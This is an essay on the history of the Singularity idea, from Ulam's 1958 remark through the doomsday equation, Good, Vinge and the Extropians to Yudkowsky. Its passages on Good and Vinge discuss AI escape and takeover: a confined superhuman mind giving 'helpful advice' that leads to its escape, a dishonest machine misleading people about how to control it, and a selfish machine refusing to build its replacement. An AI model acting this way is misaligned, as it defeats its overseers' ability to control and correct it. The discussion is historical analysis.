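# The Singularity: the history of the idea, and what its supporters would be supporting

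## What the word means, and what a person could be supporting

The Singularity is a supposed turning point at which accelerating technology, above all computing, produces an intelligence greater than human intelligence and ends human history as we know it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in print in this connection in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied it to intelligent machines in 1983 and 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership with a 2005 book. The term has no agreed definition. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings in use. Nikola Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) lists sixteen and invites readers to write the seventeenth.

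A few other terms recur in almost every discussion of the Singularity. Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold, is a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves its successor, which then makes further improvements. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death.

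People also speak of supporting the Singularity, which is odd. One supports something that could lose, such as a party or a policy. Writers on the Singularity usually present it as something that will happen anyway, so it is hard to see what support could add.

Marxists ran into the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler asked why people who believed in an inevitable revolution needed a party to bring it about, when nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov called the example absurd, because human action is not among the conditions that cause an eclipse. The Singularity, however, plainly does depend on human action. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) predicted that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", which include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He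 thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people (or the machines) would not want to take the next step. On this reading, the Singularity is certain only as long as enough people keep working towards it and nobody stops them. Chalmers added that even if it is inevitable, people could still try to improve the world that comes after. A person could therefore support the Singularity itself if it is avoidable, or a particular form of it if it is not.

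### Six questions

A supporter of the Singularity may have views on six questions: what happens, how it happens, when it happens, whether it would be good, what anyone should do about it, and what the supporter personally hopes for. A supporter can have a view on any of these without having one on the rest.

Definitions of the Singularity differ widely on what would happen. Chalmers describes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He considers the core sense to lie between these. It is an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway rise in intelligence. Singularity University, which runs courses on fast-improving technologies, uses the word for something much smaller. Transpolitica's *What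 is the Singularity?* explains that this usage covers the kind of disruption that digital photography caused to film. Sandberg's list includes an inflection point, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Anyone who supports that version is endorsing a forecast of slowing progress, which is nearly the opposite of what most listeners would understand.

Several mechanisms could lead to the same event. Recursive self-improvement is the best known, but Sandberg also describes a version without acceleration. Machine ability rises at a steady pace from a very low level, and few people notice while it is far below the human range. It then passes through that range, which is fairly narrow, and continues to rise. Vinge allowed for computer networks, brain-computer interfaces and improved biology as well as AI, so a supporter of his Singularity need not prefer any one of them. Eliezer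 Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the main accounts into three schools and complained that their strongest claims contradict one another.

Chalmers collected several predicted dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later dropped), and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010, and put its chances before 2100 at somewhat better than even. He still took the argument seriously because his version requires only human-level AI "within centuries". A failed date therefore counts against the forecaster and against methods that depend on dates, but it does not refute the bare claim.

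The word "singularity" tends to obscure the question of whether the event would be good. Transpolitica notes that some speakers seem to assume a glorious outcome, and cites against them the science-fiction author David Brin, who distinguished a positive singularity from a negative one. Technology advances spectacularly in both, but in the negative one it does so in ways that people now alive would find loathsome. Chalmers also distinguishes what is good for a given person and those she cares about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad in the personal sense, but somebody who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could call it an improvement.

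Judging whether the singularity would be good or bad also doesn't settle what to do. Some people may expect a wonderful outcome and want to go slowly to avoid spoiling it. Others may dread the outcome but still want to build the machine. Chalmers encountered the second attitude at the West Point military academy, where he discussed with cadets and staff whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of AI at or above the human level because of the risks. The consensus was that the government would not, since prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first.

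Personal hopes are the least closely tied to the forecast. Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity covers the whole cycle of human life, "including death itself". Michael Anissimov, a writer who wanted to restore the older, narrower meaning, insisted that the definition centres on a greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress. In the passage, which Danaylov quotes, he wrote "No life extension." A person can expect the Singularity but also expect to die before it comes, or expect to be alive for it and want no part in it.

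### Two people with one forecast

Suppose Maria and Tom both expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence in 2045 unless somebody prevents it. Maria believes it will end disease and poverty. She wants governments to fund the research without restricting it, and she hopes to upload her mind and live for thousands of years. Tom believes superintelligence would take control of human affairs away from humans and might kill everyone. He wants a treaty that bans the research, and he hopes for an ordinary old age.

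Maria and Tom agree about the progress of computers, so no new chip or test result will resolve their disagreement. Both support the Singularity if "supporting" means accepting the forecast, but if it means wanting the thing to happen, only Maria does, and Tom has organised against it. Tom may well take the forecast more seriously than many enthusiasts do.

However, the six answers are not completely independent. Tom's treaty makes sense only if people can prevent the event, so he cannot also hold that it will happen whatever people do. Maria's hope requires that an upload would be conscious and that it would be her. Both of these claims about minds could be false even if all her predictions about dates and machines were correct.

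### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula has no finite or defined value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Whether a growing quantity reaches such a point depends on how its growth rate changes with its size.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. For a quantity x that grows at rate k,

dx/dt = kx, and so x = x₀e^(kt),

where x₀ is the starting value. Any finite time t gives a finite x, and the doubling time never changes. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten compares a bank account that earns 1 per cent a year, and so doubles in about 70 years, with computers. He uses Moore's law in its looser form, a doubling of speed and capacity every 18 months, which over roughly fifty years comes to 33 doublings,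 or about a ten-billion-fold increase. The second curve is far steeper than the first, but neither contains a special date.

Hyperbolic growth is different because the percentage rate itself rises with size:

dx/dt = kx².

The rate is now kx, so a quantity that has doubled is also growing twice as fast in percentage terms. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the reciprocal, 1/x, which falls by the same amount k in every unit of time. Something that falls steadily from a positive value must reach zero, and 1/x does so at the time T = 1/(kx₀). Turning the fraction over again gives

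x = 1/(k(T − t)),

which is infinite at t = T.

If x = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, both quantities begin by growing at 10 per cent a year, and T is ten years away.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% a year |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 20% a year |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 100% a year |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 1,000% a year |
| 10 | 2.7 | no finite value | no finite value |

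For the first five years, an observer with imperfect data could easily confuse the two curves. The exponential doubles about every seven years. The hyperbola's first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

The square in the equation can come from ordinary assumptions. Sandberg works through a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more existing technology to build on. Better technology in turn feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its own square. In the more general form dx/dt = gx^φ, growth is exponential when the exponent φ equals 1, and never reaches infinity, but it reaches infinity at a finite date whenever φ is greater than 1. With the starting values above and g = 0.1, that takes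 ten years if the exponent is 2 and a hundred years if it is 1.1. Very small differences in how strongly progress feeds on itself can therefore determine whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

Felten doubts that anything real behaves like this, and writes that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the post that the growth rate of population had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then to 0.1 and then to 1. Christiano seems to be right about the history. Several of the researchers whom Sandberg reviews found that a hyperbola fitted world population well until about 1970. But a rising growth rate need not mean a hyperbola. The economist Robin Hanson got a better fit to world output over two million years from three periods of exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling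 times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. In his model, growth speeds up in jumps and output never becomes infinite.

Few supporters need progress to become infinite. Sandberg found hardly anybody who thought infinite progress plausible, and Kurzweil's own growth law is steep but stays finite at every date. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but argues that machines could still go far beyond human capacity before they reached the limits. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite therefore works only against the strict sense of the word. Sandberg advises reading an infinite point in a growth model as a warning that some factor outside the model will take over before that date, as happened with the population curve.

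### The centre of a black hole and its edge

The word's other associations come from physics, and they mix up two features of a black hole, the singularity and the event horizon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown in spacetime itself. Physicists have no agreed definition, but the most widely accepted criterion is a path that ends and cannot be extended, so that a traveller on it would run out of spacetime after a finite time. Many physicists take such a result as a sign that general relativity has failed at that point. The event horizon lies further out. It is the boundary past which nothing can return, and no light from inside it can reach anyone outside.

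The two images suggest different claims about the future. The singularity suggests that the rules that have governed human affairs will stop applying for everyone, including the people alive at the time. The horizon suggests that people on this side cannot see across it. The rules may still hold beyond it, and life there may seem ordinary to those who live it. A supporter who has the horizon in mind therefore admits ignorance without yet predicting an upheaval. The horizon also suggests that nobody who crosses it can come back, which is a reason to make the important choices beforehand. Transpolitica draws this conclusion, arguing that once superintelligence exists it will probably be too late for humans to react.

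Vinge combined the images of the singularity and the event horizon in 1983. He compared the coming transition to the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole, but he emphasised that no one could see into it, which is a property of the horizon. Later writers often blur the two further. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* includes a description of his work that refers to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", where physics puts the horizon, and Felten describes the Singularity as a cultural event horizon.

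The idea of a dramatic turning point does not fit real horizons well, because a person crossing one would notice nothing unusual. If an astronaut falls into a black hole while flashing a light at every tick of her watch, observers at a safe distance receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals and never see her cross the horizon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no measurement she could make on the spot would show that she had crossed, because the horizon's position depends on the whole structure of spacetime, including what falls into the black hole later.

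## 1958 to 1993: from von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

Ulam used the word "singularity" in 1958, before physicists spoke of black holes, and he presumably borrowed it from mathematics. The comparison with black holes came later. Several writers had imagined machines overtaking people before 1958. Mahendra Prasad, in *AI Magazine*, credits the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. The English novelist Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. The American author John W. Campbell described something close to the Singularity in his 1932 story "The Last Evolution".

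Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, came closest to the later arguments. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from the same year. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, Turing thought humanity would still feel "greatly humbled".

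### Ulam's sentence

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

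That one sentence is all the evidence, and it is second-hand. Ulam did not say when the conversation took place, and his wording does not make clear who chose the word "singularity". He also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written his first draft in haste and had not yet corrected it (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957).

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The formula 1/x² grows without limit as x approaches 0 from either side. Near an essential singularity, a function has no such settled pattern. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches 0 from above but shrinks to 0 as x approaches from below. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing a process that becomes erratic rather than infinitely fast. He may equally have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

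The sentence does not mention thinking machines. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam describes how von Neumann studied the nervous system and began a theory of automata that he did not live to finish, but Ulam does not connect this work with the singularity. He places the remark directly after von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things.

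Some later writers attribute more to von Neumann than the evidence supports. *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, by a blogger who signs himself Socrates (2025), credits him with a "working definition" in which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid and complicated, but Ulam's sentence contains no such definition.

Ulam also assessed his friend's forecasting. Von Neumann had foreseen most of the political events that led to the Second World War, but after the war he wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too exclusively rational a view of history. He compared von Neumann's way of projecting the past forward to analytic continuation, a technique for extending a function beyond the region that its original formula covers. This technique cannot extend a function through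 an essential singularity. Ulam did not make the connection himself, but his comparison implies that von Neumann's method could not have told him what would come after the singularity.

A reader who agreed with Ulam's sentence in 1958 had to accept only that change was accelerating and that it looked as if it would end the present way of life. People who expected nuclear war and people who expected universal leisure could both have agreed.

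### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated a date for a different singularity, in the number of people on Earth, which did not involve intelligent machines.

Biologists often expect a population to grow more slowly as it fills its surroundings, because its members compete for food and space. Its growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a limit. Such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that human populations might grow differently because people can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, humanity would act like a single player in a game against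 nature. A larger population would then be better at overcoming hazards, and its percentage growth rate would rise with its size.

For a population N, they wrote this as

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k),

where a and k are constants. If k equals 1, growth is proportional to the square of the population, which is the hyperbolic growth that Kremer's model also produces. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero.

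The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that fitted them best. They found k = 0.990, almost exactly the square law, with K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87. The typical error was about 7 per cent. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the result "an astonishingly simple equation" and the paper's title a "public-relations masterpiece". The title gives the date as 13 November 2026, which corresponds to the decimal .87, but the researchers gave t₀ a margin of five and a half years either way.

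The population becomes infinite because, as on any hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In 1958 that point was 69 years away, so the next doubling would take about 35 years, the one after that about 17, and the one after that less than nine.

Von Foerster and his colleagues defended the forecast by pointing out that it reached only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But the 4 per cent is a share of calendar time. Measured in doublings, almost the whole curve lay beyond the data, because the population on their fitted curve doubled about five times in the first 1,958 years and would have had to double infinitely often in the next 69.

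The paper acknowledged that its formula failed when run backwards. The formula put the population at one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explained that its assumption about communication loses its meaning for the distant past.

They wanted to provoke an argument about birth control. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported their joke that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve because they would be squeezed to death first. Their proposed remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, which at the time meant cutting the average family to little more than two children. Anyone persuaded by the paper would have tried to prevent the singularity it predicted.

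The population did not follow the curve to the end:

| At the start of | Population given by the formula | Actual population, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 8 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8 billion |

Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026) that the population was still finite a month before the formula's doomsday. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people for October 2026, about two hundred times the real number.

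The curve's failure was hard to see for a long time. According to Alexander (2019), population growth slowed in the 1960s, which cancelled the predicted singularity. Yet the bibliography on Umpleby's website lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* (rf.mokslasplius.lt) says the two diverged around 2000.

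These dates are compatible because they refer to different quantities. The growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, but the population was slightly above the curve then and took decades to fall below it. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was still fairly accurate, a quarter of a century after the growth rate had stopped rising.

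A singularity in a formula usually marks a place where the formula fails, as Sandberg advised readers to assume. Something must change before the date when the doomsday equation reaches infinity, but the change may come much earlier, and the equation does not identify its cause. The main cause was that people had smaller families, for which the model had no term. Li and colleagues report that recent modellers of self-improving software also treat infinite progress as the point where their model breaks down. Alexander thinks AI could nevertheless bring hyperbolic growth back, because money can buy more artificial researchers even when the population grows slowly.

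### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, based his argument on a growing ability to design machines instead of a growing number of people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, written before his widely quoted version of the argument, Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology and no longer need to work. He wrote that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

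Three years later, Good (1962) described in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* how people might get there. He thought the main task was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, and for a little more money it could be a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how they had built it, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then become "explosive", by which he meant that it would advance far faster than any science ever had.

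Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. He thought that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect to each other.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would do it better than people and could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever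 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition does not establish that anybody can build such a machine. Good needed a separate argument for that, and in 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can become too large. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed for machines. If one did, his main hope for an explosive development was specially bred human geniuses, who might even find a way to remove it.

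Good infers that the machine could design better machines because it surpasses any one person, but thousands of specialists design computers, using tools and earlier designs. A machine could surpass the cleverest engineer and still be worse at designing computers than the whole industry. Good's 1962 essay offers a partial answer. Machines could exchange information much faster than people on a committee, who have to talk, so a group of machines could act as a single one. In that case, though, the explosion also depends on how many machines there are and how well they work together.

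Good's definition also covers only intellectual work. Turning a better design into a better machine takes factories, materials and testing. An ultraintelligent machine could presumably improve those too, but it could not do the physical work by thought alone. The speed of the explosion would depend partly on the slowest physical step.

Even if each machine can design a better one, an explosion does not necessarily follow. If the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the size of the last, the improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's conclusion requires that the gains not shrink this way as design becomes harder, and he gave no reason in the passage to expect that. The modellers of the 2010s and 2020s concentrated on this step in the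 argument.

The machine must also be willing to design a better one. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine that would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This removes its reason to refuse, but lets it pursue its own interest, whereas in his 1959 report Good had called for machines that served human interests.

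People often leave out the proviso about docility when they quote the passage. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, ends the sentence before the proviso, which turns the last invention into an unconditional promise. In a book extract published by Gizmodo, the documentary maker James Barrat complains about this omission and about the usual omission of the opening claim in Good's paper, that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

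The proviso makes the argument less reassuring because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. People would have to trust that explanation before they had any independent means of control, and a dishonest machine could give them false instructions. The machine would therefore have to be reliably honest and cooperative from the start, which would already make it largely safe. Good did not explain in the passage how to make a machine docile.

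The explosion argument also doesn't support the opening sentence about survival. The argument is about what would happen if somebody built the machine, while the opening sentence is about what would happen if nobody did. A person can accept either one and reject the other, as Good seems to have done later. According to Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

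Good was less exact about the date in 1965 than he had been in 1962. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument survived because its steps do not refer to a date, which also meant it could not be used to predict when the machine would arrive.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, he combined Ulam's term with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine, writing that human history would reach a kind of singularity once people created intelligences greater than their own. He thought this prospect was already making science fiction harder to write, because an intelligible story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold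 technology back.

Vinge made the full case in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave both dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years.

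Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could arrive. Researchers could build a computer that was "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network could "wake up" together with its users. The link between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists could also improve the human brain directly. This variety made Vinge more confident, since his forecast could still come true if any one approach failed. But the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they are less independent than they appear. Vinge also based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected the software to be difficult, and thought that self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

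Vinge explained the acceleration by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test variations on them. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A superhuman intelligence would run such simulations much faster than people can, and would use them to create still more intelligent successors in even less time. Vinge called this event a singularity because old models of the world would then be useless.

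Vinge's claim is narrower than Ulam's. Vinge thought von Neumann was apparently talking about normal progress, and he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected people to accumulate more technical riches than they could ever properly absorb. That outcome could satisfy a supporter of the Singularity in Ulam's sense, but Vinge would not have called it the Singularity.

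Vinge admired Good's account of the runaway but thought Good had ignored its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. In his proviso, Good assumed that such a machine could be docile, but Vinge doubted that it would stay docile.

One proposal was to confine the machine and examine its results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each day of the masters' time would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to prepare "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge used the term weak superhumanity for a mind like this, which is human but runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind, and he doubted that a dog could reach one human insight by thinking for a thousand years. The other proposal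 was to build rules into the machine. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds, and he suggested practical projects such as chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. By the end of the essay he was no longer sure, partly because one of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. He also wrote that millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from nothing might turn out to be kinder.

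### Could anyone stop it?

Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never come. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle could be right that machines cannot think. Single neurons might also be far more powerful than most researchers believed, which would make the computers of 1993 as much as ten billion times less powerful than the human brain. If the Singularity never came, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off around the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and also as the end of progress.

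But Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so laws against automation, like the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The West Point cadets who spoke to Chalmers years later reasoned the same way.

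The argument is strongest for machines that leave their owners in charge. But Vinge also believed that nobody could confine a superhuman machine. If so, the country that built one first would gain nothing over its rivals. A government that accepted both of his claims would have good reason to stop short of building one, and to seek an agreement that its rivals stop too.

One possible reply is that people could not see the Singularity coming. Vinge thought it would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who would believe they were only adjusting a few parameters. If nobody can recognise the last safe advance, competitors will treat each advance as ordinary progress and make it, so the Singularity would be unavoidable. Better warning signs or an agreement to stop well short of the danger would weaken this argument.

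Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can start. He thought people could not prevent it but could influence the conditions in which it began, even if nobody knew which push was the right one.

### What the prediction horizon rules out

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effects of the Singularity, because their job was to invent specific futures. They had once imagined galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now they ran into an "opaque wall" much closer to the present. This is the prediction horizon, the idea that humans cannot foresee events after superhuman intelligence arrives. A writer can say that a character is far more intelligent than any human, but cannot work out what ideas that character would have.

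Taken strictly, the prediction horizon supports neither enthusiasts nor pessimists, because if nobody can foresee anything beyond it, nobody can know whether life there will be good or bad. Anyone who calls the future after the Singularity unknowable and then promises that it will contain no disease contradicts themselves.

Vinge thought he could foresee some of what would happen before and after the Singularity. He predicted that, as it approached, automation would replace increasingly high-level work and radical ideas would spread ever faster. He expected that afterwards, strongly superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought that human extinction was possible.

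Forecasters' best reply is that partial predictions remain possible. A beginner at chess can predict that a champion will beat him without being able to predict the champion's moves. Muehlhauser (2012) defends a general claim of this sort against a critic of Chalmers. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, and one can argue for that without knowing what the program would then do.

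The chess prediction depends on knowing that the champion wants to win. If he wanted to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, his skill would help him do that instead. Likewise, people can't predict whether they will like what an extremely capable machine does unless they know something about its aims and whether those aims will last as the machine changes. Good's 1959 remark about giving machines the aim of serving human beings therefore matters more to an optimist than any forecast of machine intelligence.

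The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, separated the two questions in this way. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explained that the institute did not know exactly when the explosion would occur, and that it saw its job as working out how to make the explosion go well, rather than foretelling whether it would. That work requires some predictions about which actions would improve the outcome, but not a detailed picture of the world afterwards.

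Vinge also gave reasons why people might be unable to judge the outcome even if they could predict it exactly. In the best future he could imagine, people would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe. But a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a tape playing in a loop, and a mind that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

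### Agreeing with Good and agreeing with Vinge

Anyone who accepts Good's argument believes that an ultraintelligent machine would begin a runaway improvement in machine design. They must also believe that the gains would not fade, that physical production would keep up, and that the machines would cooperate in making their successors. They need not predict a date, believe that anyone will ever build the first machine, or approve of building it. Someone who wants a treaty against superintelligence could use Good's argument as their main reason. To agree with Good that humanity should build the machine early, a person would also have to accept his separate claim that human survival depends on it, and have some answer to the problem of keeping the machine docile.

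Agreeing with Vinge commits a person to more. He held that superhuman intelligence would end the human era, that nobody could reliably confine it, and that competition would defeat any attempt at a ban. Tom cannot accept the last claim and still expect his treaty to work. A person can accept Vinge's argument without being enthusiastic about it. Vinge himself admitted that he would sometimes have been more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

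Maria could accept Vinge's forecast and point out that he thought extremely long lives were possible. But his essay gives less support to her hope of personally enjoying thousands of years as an upload, because he doubted that the mind at the end of such a life would care much about the person who had started it.

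## 1991 to 2013: the first people to call themselves Singularitarians

The Extropians, a mostly American circle of transhumanists, took up the idea of the Singularity with much more enthusiasm than Vinge, who awaited it with some dread. They had formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. They tended to favour free markets, space travel, drugs to sharpen the mind, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The Observer (1995) described their T-shirts, greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and fondness for upbeat new names. Max More had changed his name from Max O'Connor, and another Extropian went by Mark Plus.

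According to the *Lexicon of Terms*, a glossary of transhumanist vocabulary, Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated this definition as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. Under either wording, a Singularitarian holds a belief about the future but need not want it to come true. Tom, who expects superintelligence and wants a treaty against it, would have qualified in 1991 just as Maria would.

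The Extropians' own Singularity was milder than Vinge's. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues argue that new technology supports more people, who then invent more technology, until progress reaches limits such as the speed of light. Progress must be fastest at some point before then, and that will happen only once in human history. They add that Vinge's horizon should recede as people approach it, because people will be able to see further ahead by then. This is a fair objection to a horizon that depends only on the pace of change, but it works less well against Vinge's own version, which he tied to the creation of superhuman intelligence.

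The FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity and supports it with a calculation from 1998. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and each synapse can signal up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ signals a second. A personal computer of the time handled about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, and a company could buy a hundred of them for the cost of hiring one engineer. The brain therefore had about 50,000 times the capacity of those hundred computers. If computer performance for the same price doubled every two years, a hundred computers would match the brain after sixteen doublings, in about 2030. The calculation covers only raw capacity, not software.

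Some Extropians looked down on people who just waited for all this. The *Lexicon of Terms* records "extropiate" as a 1997 insult aimed at optimism that leads believers to sit back instead of acting.

### Yudkowsky's nine principles

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who was twenty at the start of 2000, wanted to build a movement. He asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian", and Plus granted it, according to Yudkowsky's account, quoted on the Alignment Forum. In *SITE* (2000), an announcement posted on New Year's Day, he proposed using open-source software to start an AI industry. The target date for the Singularity was 2010.

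In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. Four of his nine principles belong to the definition. The other five describe what most Singularitarians think, and someone could reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky revised the text until April 2001.

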